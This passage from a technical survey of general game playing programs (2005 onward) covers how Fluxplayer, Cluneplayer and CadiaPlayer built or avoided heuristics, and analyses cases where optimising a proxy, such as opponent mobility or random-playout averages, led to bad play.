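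Looking two moves ahead prevents the mistake. After putting B on C, the program can only take B off again, which leaves no condition satisfied. After putting C on the table, it can put B on C and keep it there. The count of satisfied conditions is a poor guide in this position, but slightly deeper search corrects the error, which is the reverse of a Goodhart failure.

The score also depends on how the goal is written. If the rules add a third condition, that C is on the table, the goal still means the same thing, because with only three blocks C must be on the table when A is on B and B is on C. But moving C to the table now also satisfies one condition, so the right move ties with the wrong one. Schiffel acknowledges that formulas with the same meaning can receive different scores.

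### Distances, quantities and the direction of a heuristic

Many goals depend on an amount or a location, and treating them as simply true or false loses information. Fluxplayer looks for orderings, boards and quantities much as the Texas player does, but it recognises an ordering by its logical properties instead of the form of the rule. If a piece must reach the last of ten squares, the program scores the condition at 0.045 when the piece is on square 1 and 0.405 when it is on square 9. In checkers, where White wins when Black has no pieces left, White's score rises as the number of black pieces falls, so the program derives a form of material count from the goal.

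Fluxplayer also gets the sign from the goal. In Othello, Red wins if Black has fewer discs. Fluxplayer scores this comparison at about 0.62 when Red leads by 20 discs to 10 and 0.56 when Red leads by 16 to 14. In Nothello the comparison is reversed, so the same procedure would give higher scores for having fewer discs. This is a clear advantage over generating both versions and having to choose between them.

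But the goal only determines what counts at the end of the game. Schiffel defends the preference for a large lead in Othello by arguing that a player with more discs is typically more likely to win. Strong programs, however, avoid such a lead early on. An evaluation based on the goal correctly favors more discs in the final count but can favor the worse position thirty moves earlier.

### The 2006 competition

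Fluxplayer won AAAI's 2006 competition and its $10,000 prize with 2,690.75 points (AAAI, 2006). Cluneplayer, whose evaluation favoured features that change little from move to move, finished 117 points behind, and the Texas player came third with 2,370.50. A win was worth at most 100 points, so the gap between first and second was small. Kuhlmann and colleagues put their Texas player about three games behind first place after 72 matches.

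Schiffel and Thielscher used results from more than 400 matches to see where their method worked. Fluxplayer did better than its own average in games whose goal was a list of specific facts and in games that gave partial payoffs for partial success. Its largest advantage was in games whose goal involved a quantity, where it scored over 50% more than the other leading players. Its scores were about average in games that depended on distance, though Schiffel notes that many of these were so simple that every player did well.

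Fluxplayer did poorly when every available move scored the same against the goal. In Peg, a player wins by removing every peg from the board. Each move removes exactly one, so the number of pegs left gives no reason to prefer one move to another. The player needs to avoid getting stuck before the board is empty, which the count does not measure.

These comparisons suggest that the goal formula helped, but they do not isolate its effect. The categories overlap, and Fluxplayer also searched differently from its rivals, looking further along promising lines. A stronger test would have run Fluxplayer with and without the goal formula on the same games.

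### Counting steps instead of conditions

Fluxplayer's early distance measure ignored how pieces move. It added up the rows and columns between a piece and its destination, so a2 and c2 were equally far apart for every piece. A rook can get from a2 to c2 in one move, a king needs two, and a pawn can't get there at all.

Michulke and Schiffel (2012), in *Distance Features for General Game Playing Agents*, derived distances from the rules for moves. For each fact that can hold in the game, their program finds what must have held one step earlier. For a tic-tac-toe square to contain an X, it must have been blank or already contained an X. The program draws an arrow from each earlier fact to the later one. The distance from a position to a wanted fact is the length of the shortest path to it from any fact that holds now. Because the program keeps only some of the requirements for each change,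 this distance never exceeds the true number of steps.

The improvement shows even in tic-tac-toe. The old formula gives the same score to a row with two Xs and a blank square as to a row with two Xs and an O, because both satisfy two of the three conditions for a win. The new formula gives the third condition of the blocked row a score of zero because there is no path from an O to an X.

Distances matter more in Breakthrough, in which each player starts with two rows of pawns on a chessboard and the first to reach the far side wins. They lead the program to prefer advanced pawns and central ones, since a pawn in the centre can reach more of the winning squares. Without distances, the program would rate every position before the win the same.

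Michulke and Schiffel played the new version against the 2010 version of Fluxplayer, which had the older distances, in 19 games with about 100 matches each. The new version did better in three games, including Breakthrough, and worse in four, with little difference in the rest. They attributed the worse results in three of those four games to the new distances taking longer to compute, so the program could not search as far. Schiffel also reports that preparing the distances took a fraction of a second for tic-tac-toe but up to several minutes and gigabytes of memory for games as complex as checkers, which could use up the whole start clock.

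The fourth loss was in Breakthrough Suicide, which has the same board and moves as Breakthrough, but the player who reaches the far side first loses. The new version measured distance more accurately and played worse. Michulke and Schiffel explain that it tried to keep its pawns as far as possible from the far side and let the opponent capture those that had advanced. With fewer pawns it had fewer moves to spare, so it soon had to push the rest towards the losing row. A good evaluation would have estimated how many moves the player could still make before being forced across, instead of the fewest moves it would need to get there.

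This is good evidence of a transfer failure, because the two games differ only in who wins, and the same distances helped in one and hurt in the other. Slower search is an unlikely explanation, since the new version won at Breakthrough despite the same extra computation. A misinterpreted goal doesn't explain the result either, since in the other game the evaluation correctly favored staying away from the far side. The new version estimated distance better, but distance was the wrong thing to measure in that game.

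## 2005 to 2007: Cluneplayer and the final it lost by giving away pieces

Cluneplayer, written by James Clune at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the first general game playing competition in 2005 and came second to Fluxplayer in 2006. Fluxplayer derived its evaluation from the winning condition, while Cluneplayer tested general heuristics in practice games and gave the most weight to those that seemed to correlate with winning. This worked well in many games, but in the final game of 2006 it led Cluneplayer to give away its pieces.

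### Weights from practice games

During the start clock, Cluneplayer played the new game and assigned weights to heuristics such as mobility and goal proximity. It then used these weights to compare moves during the match. Genesereth and Björnsson credit the method with the 2005 victory.

Practice games can reveal a heuristic's sign, as can the internal tournament that the Texas player adopted in 2006. Cluneplayer also used practice games to estimate how much each heuristic mattered. Inverse mobility is a natural heuristic to include. *Heuristic Search*, lecture slides from Stanford's general game playing course, advises that it is often better to restrict the opponent's moves while keeping one's own options open.

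The final game in 2005, Racetrack Corridor, suited a player of this kind well. Each player has a piece at one end of a track three squares wide and five long, and tries to reach the other end first. Both players move at the same time, and each can either advance or place one of four walls on the opponent's track. The remaining distance is an obvious guide to who is winning, and practice games are short because play stops after 20 moves.

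Longer games leave time for fewer practice games. A heuristic unrelated to winning will still typically show a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, over 25 independent games, and about 0.1 over 100. The practice games may also be badly played, and a heuristic that separates winners from losers among weak players may not do so among players who look several moves ahead. Genesereth and Björnsson call the method error prone and give the 2006 final as their example.

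### The lost game

The final game was a checkers variant with compulsory captures. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, Cluneplayer had given heavy weight to inverse mobility, or limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it could find to do this was to sacrifice pieces. It usually had no chance to recapture.

This looked attractive because captures are compulsory in checkers. A player can usually move any of several pieces, but when one of them can jump an enemy piece, only captures are legal. A program can therefore cut the opponent's choice to a single move by putting a piece where the opponent has to take it. After the capture, the opponent's other moves become legal again and the program is a piece down. The program can then restrict the opponent again by offering another piece.

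The game was very probably cylinder checkers, in which the left and right edges of the board are joined. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, writes that the 2006 competition introduced this game and that its jumps are forced. Schiffel and Thielscher's Fluxplayer project page lists a newspaper report on their victory headlined "Zug um Zug auf dem Zylinder" (move by move on the cylinder). Genesereth and Björnsson do not name the variant, so this evidence is indirect.

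If the game was cylinder checkers, the sacrifices were even worse than they would have been in ordinary checkers, because Cluneplayer was giving away the pieces that determined its payoff. A player wins ordinary checkers by leaving the opponent without a move, so inverse mobility at least resembles the goal. In cylinder checkers, the payoff is proportional to the difference in the number of pieces, and leaving the opponent without a move only ends the game, which otherwise stops after 50 moves.

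Neither Clune nor the Fluxplayer team discussed the game in their 2007 papers, and Genesereth and Björnsson, writing about six years later, do not report the weights, the search depth or the moves. The loss was not typical of the program. In his dissertation summary, *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, Clune (2011) reports that his programs came first or second in three consecutive competitions. The 2006 title also did not depend on one game, since AAAI describes a qualification round followed by a runoff.

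### Looking for features that change slowly

Clune's 2007 paper describes his project after the lost final. Its main example is cylinder checkers, which was probably the game played in that final, so the paper shows how the later program would have evaluated it.

The program first collects expressions from the rules, such as the one for a cell that contains a black king. It turns each expression into numbers in up to three ways. It can count the matches in the current position, which gives the number of black kings. It can measure a distance, such as the number of rows between the red pieces and the far side of the board, where they become kings. If the expression has several conditions, it can also compute the fraction that hold, so in Connect Four, three in a row counts as 0.75 of a win.

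The program also looks for symmetry. In cylinder checkers, red and black pieces appear in the same number of rules and each side starts with twelve. The program infers that the two piece counts are counterparts and adds their difference as a feature, which measures material advantage.

Most of the resulting features are useless, and Clune's main test for discarding them is stability. The program plays random moves to collect sample positions and computes

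stability = variance of the feature over all sample positions / average squared change from one position to the next.

Suppose a feature rises steadily from 0 to 10 over ten moves. Its variance is 10 and each squared change is 1, so its stability is 10. If it instead jumps between 0 and 10 at every move, its variance is 25 and each squared change is 100, so its stability is only 0.25. Clune considered a quantity that swings wildly a poor basis for judging a position.

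This resembles Christensen and Korf's criterion that an evaluation should stay constant along a line of best play. Clune's version is easier to apply to an unknown game because it needs only random moves. It is weaker, though, because random play shows how a feature changes when neither side is trying to win.

### Payoff, control and termination

Clune then builds a simplified model of the game from the stable features. The model has three parts.

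The payoff P estimates what the player would receive, on the usual scale from 0 to 100. To find a feature's sign, the program constructs two artificial positions that differ only in the relevant fact, treats both as the end of the game and compares their payoffs. If an extra red piece raises Red's payoff, the feature gets a positive sign. When several features affect the payoff, the program weights them by stability.

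Control C is a measure of relative mobility. For Red, it starts from

(Red's legal moves − Black's legal moves) / (largest total number of moves in any sample position).

The program fits a formula that predicts this number from stable features, such as the difference in pieces, and evaluates positions with the formula rather than the number itself. Schiffel explains that the immediate count can mislead when players take turns and in positions where every available move does harm.

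Termination T estimates the probability that the game is over. The program fits a straight line to the sample positions, labeling each one 1 if the game is finished and 0 if it is not. Clune wanted control to matter most in the opening and payoff to matter most near the end.

The three parts combine into one evaluation:

v = T·P + (1 − T)·((50 + 50C)·S_C + P·S_P)

S_C and S_P are shares that add up to 1 and reflect the stability of control and payoff. Ten minutes of analysis gave these values for Red in cylinder checkers, where "men" are pieces that have not become kings:

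| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Payoff P | 50 + 10 × (all red pieces − all black pieces) |
| Control C | 0.087 × (red kings − black kings) + 0.042 × (red men − black men) |
| Termination T | 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before step 50) |
| Shares | S_C = 0.659, S_P = 0.341 |

Termination barely reduces the weight of control here. It is only 0.081 with one step left, so control still makes up 61% of the evaluation, down from about two thirds at the start. This matters little as long as control is itself a count of pieces, but it would matter a great deal if the program used the actual number of legal moves.

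### The price of a sacrificed man

An example with these values shows how a program can come to prefer a sacrifice. It is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the 2006 program, whose weights are unknown. Suppose the sides have equal material, with eight moves each and 20 steps left, so T is 0.043. The largest total number of moves in the sample is 20. By offering a man, the program cuts its opponent to one move, and it can do this repeatedly while keeping eight moves of its own. (The count for each side is the number of moves it would have if it were its turn.)

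Suppose the program has lost one man and has just offered another. Its payoff estimate is 40. With the actual move counts, C = (8 − 1)/20 = 0.35 and

v = 0.043 × 40 + 0.957 × (67.5 × 0.659 + 40 × 0.341) = 57.3.

With Clune's formula, control depends on the missing piece instead, which gives C = −0.042 and v = 45.0. The next table shows the sacrifices from the start, with T fixed at 0.043.

| Position | Opponent's moves | Men lost | v with actual move counts | v with Clune's control formula |
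|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sacrifice | 8 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| First man offered | 1 | 0 | 61.0 | 50.0 |
| First man taken | 8 | 1 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Second man offered | 1 | 1 | 57.3 | 45.0 |
| Second man taken | 8 | 2 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Third man offered | 1 | 2 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

With actual move counts, a program that evaluates positions immediately after its own move offers the man because doing so raises its score from 50 to 61. If it searched one reply further, the score would be 46.3 and it would not offer the man. This is known as the horizon problem, where the search stops just before the reply that exposes the loss. Shannon's rule of scoring only quiet positions would prevent this sacrifice.

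Simply searching deeper is a less reliable cure. A program that looks three moves ahead counts the first man as lost, but it can offer a second at the end of the line and reach 57.3, which still beats a quiet line that ends at 50. (It would do better still to make a quiet move first and offer its first man at the end of the line, so it might keep putting the sacrifice off.)

With these weights, losing a man lowers the evaluation by 3.7 points, and taking a move away from the opponent raises it by 1.6. Any sacrifice that removes at least three moves for each man lost therefore raises the evaluation. With Clune's control formula, losing a man lowers the evaluation by 5.0 points, and limiting the opponent's moves adds nothing. The evaluation becomes a count of material in which a king is worth about 1.3 men.

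Even with actual move counts, the result depends on the shares. If S_C and S_P were swapped, the position with one man lost and another on offer would score 49.0, slightly below the starting value. Clune's method would probably have shifted the shares this way, because the actual number of moves fluctuates much more than the number of pieces and would have received a lower stability. His later method thus guards against the sacrifice both by predicting mobility from lasting features and by giving less weight to quantities that fluctuate.

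### Results in five games

To test his evaluations, Clune played his program against a version that differed only in how it scored unfinished positions. That version used a simple heuristic called early payoff, which is the payoff the rules would assign if the game ended immediately.

| Game | Time for analysis | What the new evaluation mainly measured | Mean score of the new evaluation | Mean score of early payoff |
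|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder checkers | 10 minutes | Material | 59 | 41 |
| Racetrack Corridor | 10 minutes | Distance to the goal | 100 | 10 |
| Othello | 30 minutes | Discs in corners and on edges | 75 | 25 |
| Chess | 2 hours | Material | 100 | 0 |
| Chinese checkers, six players | 10 minutes | Distance to the goal | 42 | 30 |

The new evaluation did better in every game, but the opponent was often weak. Clune describes early payoff as poor for chess, where the payoff rules depend on checkmate and give almost no information about an ordinary position. In cylinder checkers, early payoff already counts pieces, which explains the narrow margin. Clune reports that he ran every game several times but not how many, so the reliability of the smaller differences is unclear. He also did not compare his program with a version without the stability test, so the results support the whole method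 more than stability in particular. The two hours of analysis for chess also far exceeded the longest start clock, which was 40 minutes.

The best evidence for stability comes from Othello, where a feature that changes slowly is valuable. The program rejected the total number of discs, which changes sharply as players flip them back and forth, and kept only the discs in the corners and along the edges. An opponent can never flip a corner disc, because flipping a disc requires enclosing it from both sides.

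The individual weights are much less convincing:

| Feature (own discs minus the opponent's) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lower right corner | 3.361 |
| Upper right corner | 2.015 |
| Lower left corner | 1.221 |
| Upper left corner | 0.789 |
| Upper edge | 1.379 |
| Lower edge | 1.114 |
| Right edge | 0.646 |
| Left edge | 0.592 |

The four corners of an Othello board are equivalent, but one gets more than four times the weight of another, probably because of chance variation in the sample. A program that searches with these weights would give up the upper left corner to win the lower right one, although the exchange gains nothing. Cluneplayer also found no stable feature that predicted control, so mobility dropped out of the evaluation. Mobility is a useful heuristic in Othello, and it was discarded along with the misleading count of all discs.

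In chess, the program found no stable feature related to the payoff and relied entirely on control. It ranked the pieces in the usual order, from queen to pawn, but it valued a pawn at only 0.004 and an extra empty square on the player's own first rank at 0.022. It would therefore give up five pawns to clear one more square. Clune explains that clearing this rank gives the major pieces more moves by letting them out from behind the pawns. The program still won every point against early payoff, so that opponent evidently could do little to punish a distorted evaluation. Predicting mobility from lasting features removed the reward for sacrifices in checkers, but it did not make mobility a good proxy for winning.

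### Which kind of failure the final was

The lost final best fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In ordinary play, a checkers player's shortage of moves is often a symptom of a bad position, in which the player has lost pieces or become hemmed in. Cluneplayer restricted its opponent's moves by giving away pieces, which improved the opponent's position by a piece each time.

The regressional variant may have contributed. If inverse mobility happened to do well in the practice games, Cluneplayer would have given it too much weight. The extremal variant fits less well, because random games of checkers also contain many compulsory captures and the individual positions were not exotic, although a whole series of sacrifices with no compensation was unusual. The final gives no sign of the adversarial variant. Fluxplayer took the pieces because the rules obliged it to, which required no information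 about how Cluneplayer evaluated positions.

The loss may also have been a transfer failure, depending on how inverse mobility related to winning before Cluneplayer began to optimise it. The program had estimated the heuristic's weight in the game it was about to play, so inverse mobility presumably correlated with winning in the practice games. The final was a Goodhart failure if that correlation was real, but if it was an accident of a small sample, Cluneplayer had applied a general rule of thumb to a game where it never held. Replaying the match with inverse mobility only as a tie-breaker would help to distinguish these explanations. The pattern of sacrifices makes a Goodhart failure more likely, because the program was exploiting a particular way of lowering the move count.

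### What stability leaves open

Stability would have made this failure less likely, but it does not measure whether a feature predicts winning. A counter that goes up by one at each step of a 50-step game has a stability of about 217, far above that of any plausible measure of advantage, yet it does not show who is ahead. Clune's program would exclude the counter from the payoff because it does not affect the players' rewards, which is a separate test from stability.

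Stability also cannot determine a feature's sign. Reversing the sign leaves both variances unchanged, so maximising discs is as stable as minimising them. Clune gets the sign by comparing artificial final positions, so the sign can be wrong earlier in the game. Fluxplayer's use of the goal has the same problem.

In some games, a volatile quantity matters more than a stable one. Players win the L game by leaving the opponent without a move, and the number of pieces never changes, so a control formula based on piece counts would be useless, while the number of immediately available moves would be a good guide. Schiffel considers mobility a successful general heuristic for Cluneplayer, but he notes that it can mislead in some games and that detecting them automatically is an open problem. He also notes that Cluneplayer estimates stability from random matches, although real matches are not random,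 and that no one had studied the effect of the choice and number of sample matches.

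## 2007 to 2014: random playouts in place of heuristics

Cluneplayer played random games to find out which features were reliable. CadiaPlayer, written by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson at Reykjavík University, used simulated games to choose its moves and had no evaluation function. It won the general game playing competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. Tak, Winands and Björnsson report in *N-Grams and the Last-Good-Reply Policy applied in General Game Playing* that the winners from 2009 to 2011, Ary and TurboTurtle, also relied on simulation. By 2008 even Cluneplayer could switch to simulation in games where that seemed suitable.

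### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

CadiaPlayer's method is Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates as many complete games as it can before its time runs out. It keeps a tree of positions near the current one, and for each move in the tree it records how often it has tried the move and the average payoff that followed. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Selection.* The program follows the tree from the current position, choosing moves for all players by a formula that weighs past success against lack of trials.
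2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. *Playout.* From there it plays random moves for everyone until the game ends.
4. *Backup.* It uses the final payoff to update the average of every move it passed through in the tree.

The formula in the first step is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. In position s, the program selects the move a with the highest value of

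Q(s, a) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the move's average payoff, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number that chose the move. The second term is large for moves the program has seldom tried. CadiaPlayer sets C to 40, with payoffs from 0 to 100. Suppose a position has had 1,000 visits and its best move averages 60 over 700 of them, which gives a value of 64. A move that averages 50 has a value of 60.5 after 100 visits but 66.6 after 40, so the program would try it again only in the second case.

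The formula also steers the simulated opponent towards moves that are good for its own side. As simulations accumulate, both sides concentrate on their best moves and the averages approach the minimax values.

### What CadiaPlayer's results show

Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) report in *CADIAPLAYER* that the 2007 preliminaries lasted four weeks and included more than 40 types of game. In the second half, which had the more complex games, CadiaPlayer took over 85% of the available points, and its closest rivals all took well under 70%. These results are better evidence than the finals, which had only a handful of games per round. The 2008 preliminaries were closer, and the program came sixth in 2009 and third in 2010. Competitions also compare whole programs, so we can't tell from CadiaPlayer's victories how much giving up heuristics helped. For example, it typically ran its simulations on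 4 to 12 processors at once, which is easier to arrange for playouts than for minimax.

In controlled experiments, Björnsson and Finnsson played 250 matches in each of eight games between the UCT player and simpler simulation players. UCT won between 77% (in Othello) and 93% (in Connect Four and checkers) of the points against a player that kept no tree and chose all its simulated moves at random. It won between 69% and 89% against one that kept a tree but did not use the UCT formula. A UCT player with twice the thinking time won 63% to 78% against an otherwise identical player. UCT is evidently a good way to use playouts, but none of these opponents had an evaluation function, so the experiments don't show whether playouts are better than heuristics.

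The best argument for the change is that every playout ends in a position where the rules assign a payoff. A program that simulates Nothello receives the payoffs of Nothello, so it doesn't need to find a board, recognise a piece or decide whether discs are good or bad. Björnsson and Finnsson add that a minimax program with a bad heuristic will pursue the wrong objective for the whole game, while a simulation player with bad guidance recovers after enough playouts.

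But both sides play at random in a playout, so the average payoff estimates a player's chance of winning against random play, which is a proxy for the chance of winning against a competent opponent. The proxy is often good because the player with the better position tends to win more of the random games. It is good in a new game only if that relation holds there too.

### One good reply out of ten

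Suppose a program considers a move to which the opponent has ten replies. Nine lose immediately for the opponent, and the tenth wins immediately. The move's minimax value is a loss, but it wins 90% of uniformly random playouts. The program also has a safe move that forces a win, but that move wins only 60% of its playouts because the win requires careful play.

A program that only averages random playouts will choose the losing move, and simulating more games does not help, because it only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. The standard error of the 90% estimate is 3 percentage points with 100 playouts and 0.3 with 10,000.

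UCT corrects the mistake by changing which replies it simulates. It tries each reply once, finds that the tenth is best for the opponent, and then keeps simulating that one. With CadiaPlayer's setting of C, it doesn't try any of the other nine again until the move has had about 800 visits.

| Visits to the move | Visits to the winning reply | Average score of the move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
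| 15 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 11 | 45% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |

The correction is fast here because the reply is inside the tree and wins immediately. The program stores nothing during a playout, so the same kind of move scores 90% again whenever it comes up there, and the error passes back into the tree. Björnsson and Finnsson found such a case in Breakthrough, a race between two armies of pawns. Their program initially favored advancing a pawn to a square where the opponent could capture it, because every reply except the capture lost by force.

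The estimate is worse when the refutation takes several accurate moves. If the opponent has to find the one right move out of ten twice in a row, random playouts score the losing move at 99%. With three such moves, the score rises to 99.9%, and the first of them scores only slightly better for the opponent than the alternatives, so UCT samples it little more often than the others.

### Search traps in chess

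Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call a position a search trap if a player has just moved into it and the opponent can now force a quick win. The trap's level is the number of moves in that win, counting both sides. They looked for traps in 200 chess games between grandmasters and 200 games in which a chess program's heuristic chose about two thirds of the moves and the rest were random. After 47 moves by both sides combined, the player to move could move into a shallow trap in roughly 12% of the grandmaster games and up to 15% of the others. They expect such traps to be very rare in Go, where territory decides the game and one line of play can hardly end dozens of moves before another.

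They then gave UCT as much search effort as minimax needs to detect each trap. Moves are scored from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a trap move should score −1.

| Trap | UCT's preferred move | Minimax's preferred move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

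UCT ranked the trap move below the other two every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the margin was 0.01 or less. Each level's figures come from a single board, so the order could be luck. In a more telling test, Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT in the trap position itself and allowed it ten times the effort of minimax. It recognised the level-3 trap, and its estimate quickly fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 the estimate typically stayed above −0.15, although some runs did find the level-7 trap. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time looking beyond the fifth move in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% beyond the seventh in the level-7 trap, although it didn't need to look that far ahead to recognise either trap.

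Minimax finds these traps because the loss is close enough for its search to reach the actual payoff. UCT also reaches actual payoffs, but most of them come from playouts in which the opponent misses the win. The average playout result is therefore a better guide in Go than in chess. Piece counts also work better in some games than in others, and the difference is larger for them. Finnsson and Björnsson, in *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, describe simulation players as "hopeless" in many chess-like games compared with players that use minimax and heuristics.

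### When more simulations lead to worse moves

In the trap experiments, UCT gained little from extra search. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) asked whether extra search could make UCT's choices worse, as it can for minimax. They built artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. Every move from a losing position loses. From a winning position, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does.

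A short calculation shows why averaging fails in such games. With γ = 1 and ten moves per turn, a wrong move resembles the one in the earlier example, because nine of the opponent's ten replies return the win to the program. The table gives the share of positions that are won for the program with correct play.

| Further moves after the program's choice | After the right move | After a wrong move |
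|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 90.9% |

The gap shrinks tenfold with each further move. A program that evaluated every position perfectly, but spread its visits evenly and averaged the results, would have almost no basis for choosing a move after searching three moves deep, and would have done better to stop right after its own move. Nguyen and Ramanujan turn this into a theorem. At γ = 1, UCT with a budget of N positions becomes pathological, even with a perfect evaluation, if the exploration constant C is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)). For 100 positions this bound is about 330, on a scale where payoffs differ by at most 2. No sensible program would explore so much, so the theorem alone has little bearing on practice.

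For their experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, for every combination of settings, and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations. To imitate a realistic evaluation, they drew scores from the distribution that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. At γ = 1, accuracy fell with more search for every exploration constant, number of moves per turn and evaluation they tried. At γ = 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and heavy exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly from about γ = 0.7 upward.

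They also estimated critical rates in chess, using four samples of about 20,000 positions each. About 40% to 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9, and later in the game most rates were close to 0 or 1. This makes the model more plausible for chess, but the estimate probably overstates the danger because it counts any positive Stockfish score as a win and any negative one as a loss. In a balanced position, a trivial inaccuracy can therefore count as a losing blunder. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT is pathological in real games. In their artificial games, UCT's pathology is a pure Goodhart failure, like minimax pathology.

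UCT's convergence to the minimax value does not rule this out, because it is guaranteed only with unlimited search. Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that in the worst case the time UCT needs to converge can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### Games that random play rarely finishes

A playout returns a real payoff only if it reaches the end of the game. Björnsson and Finnsson found that simulation works particularly well in games like Othello, where every move fills a square and brings the end closer. It can work poorly in games like Skirmish, a simplified chess in which both sides may move pieces back and forth for a long time. Many competition games limit the number of moves. If the rules score an unfinished game as a draw, a playout that hits the limit gets the same score no matter who was ahead.

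Finnsson and Björnsson measured the effect with a simple race. Each player has ten runners in separate lanes, but only some of the runners advance when moved. The game is a draw if nobody finishes within the move limit, which they varied from 18 to 288. The program played 2,000 games at each setting against a perfect opponent. Raising the limit helped at first, because more playouts produced a winner, but then hurt, because longer playouts left time for fewer of them. The program came close to its best results once about 30% of playouts finished naturally.

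This suggests that a program can still play competently when most of its playouts are wasted, though the figure comes from one artificial game. When each side had more runners that could advance, more playouts finished but the program played worse, because it could keep up with its opponent only by moving the same runner every turn, and the extra runners gave it more wrong moves to choose from.

A program can also stop long playouts early. In 2012, Finnsson's *Generalized Monte-Carlo Tree Search Extensions for General Game Playing* added a rule to end long, uninformative playouts. Together with a second change, the rule made a leading program significantly stronger. But a program that stops a playout early must still score the position, and it can either call every such position a draw or use an evaluation function.

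### Heuristics return as guides

By 2008, CadiaPlayer had begun to guide its playouts. It recorded each move's average payoff regardless of the position, and in playouts it chose moves with high averages more often. In Breakthrough, where capturing an advanced pawn is usually right wherever the other pieces stand, the guided version won 89% of its matches against the unguided one. It won 59% in Othello and about half in Connect Four, where few moves are good in every position.

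By 2010 the program was using material as well. Finnsson and Björnsson's *CadiaPlayer* describes how it learned piece values from simulated games and then favoured capturing valuable pieces with less valuable ones. In Skirmish it typically valued a pawn at 5, a knight or bishop at 10 and a rook at 13. It derived these values from payoffs in the game it was playing, so it did not have to assume that owning pieces is good.

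Walędzik and Mańdziuk, in *An Automatically-Generated Evaluation Function in General Game Playing*, went further with Guided UCT. Like Clune's program, theirs builds features from expressions in the rules, and it generates thousands of them (4,343 in checkers and 28,163 in chess). It calculates each feature's stability and its correlation with the results of random playouts, keeps the 30 most promising features, and weights each by the product of its stability and correlation. At every step of a playout, the program has a 10% chance of stopping and returning the evaluation instead of a payoff. At most 12% of playouts last 20 moves and about one in 200 last 50, so in a long game such as chess the evaluation almost entirely replaces the terminal payoff.

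The researchers compared Guided UCT with plain UCT in over 1,000 matches for most of the games. To check whether the evaluation itself was useful, they also played Guided UCT against a version that stopped playouts the same way but scored every unfinished game as a draw. In the last three columns, 100 means that Guided UCT won every match against this version, and −100 means it lost every match.

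| Game | Guided UCT against plain UCT | Against draw scores, 5 seconds per move | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Much better | 44 | 44 | 54 |
| Checkers | Much better, but less so with more time | 85 | 94 | 85 |
| Connect Four | Better | 56 | 39 | 36 |
| Connect5 (five in a row) | Mixed, slightly worse overall | 25 | 30 | 43 |
| Othello | Much worse with more time | 25 | 14 | −11 |

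The evaluation helped most in chess and checkers, where material is a good guide and playouts are weak. Othello was the worst of the 13 games Walȩdzik and Mańdziuk had tried, which is why they included it. The evaluation they print for Black penalises red discs and rewards a lead in discs, although strong players avoid such a lead early in the game. It also treats edges and corners as valuable on only one side of the board. The disc count is probably included because it correlates with winning when both sides play at random. Guided UCT takes the signs of its heuristics from playouts, so errors in the playouts can carry over into the evaluation.

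In Othello, the evaluation helped at 5 seconds per move but appeared to hurt at 30. This would be expected if search were exploiting the evaluation's errors, but the evidence is weak because the margin of error at 30 seconds is 11 points and the opponent also had more time.

In *Self-Adaptation of Playing Strategies in General Game Playing*, Maciej Świechowski and Jacek Mańdziuk (2013) gave their MINI-Player six ways to choose moves in playouts: at random, by goal proximity, by mobility, by counts of symbols such as pieces, by the move's past success, and by how much the resulting position differs from recent ones. MINI-Player chooses among these strategies as UCT chooses among moves, instead of committing to one evaluation. It uses the strategies with the highest average payoffs more often while still trying the others.

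The program reached the final round of the 2012 competition. In tests of 270 matches per game against a plainer version of itself, it scored 79% in checkers and 75% in Free for All, but only 40% in Pentago and 39% in Pilgrimage. Against a 2011 version of CadiaPlayer, it did better in five games and worse in four.

The strategies' value, measured before the first move, depended heavily on the game. In Connect Four, goal proximity raised the average payoff of playouts from 55 to 78. In Connect Four Suicide, where completing a line loses, it scored 51, slightly below random play. Mobility did not rank in the top two in any of the nine games. In checkers, it scored 64 against 49 for random play, but counting symbols scored 79.

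In Pentago, goal proximity had an average payoff of 76, against 49 for random play and less for every other strategy, so MINI-Player would have used it heavily. Yet against CadiaPlayer, a version that added only the strategies scored 31%, down from 45% for the plain version. A version with only MINI-Player's other change, a new rule for choosing the final move, scored 46%, which suggests that the strategies caused the drop. MINI-Player's simulated opponent chose moves only by their past success or at random. The program selected goal proximity because it easily beat this opponent, but CadiaPlayer was much stronger.

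## 2007 to 2026: heuristics learned in some games and tested in others

A general game player has only minutes to find out whether a heuristic works in a new game. Researchers with more time have measured how well simple heuristics work in hundreds of games. They have also trained programs in one game and tested them in another.

### One heuristic at a time in 695 games

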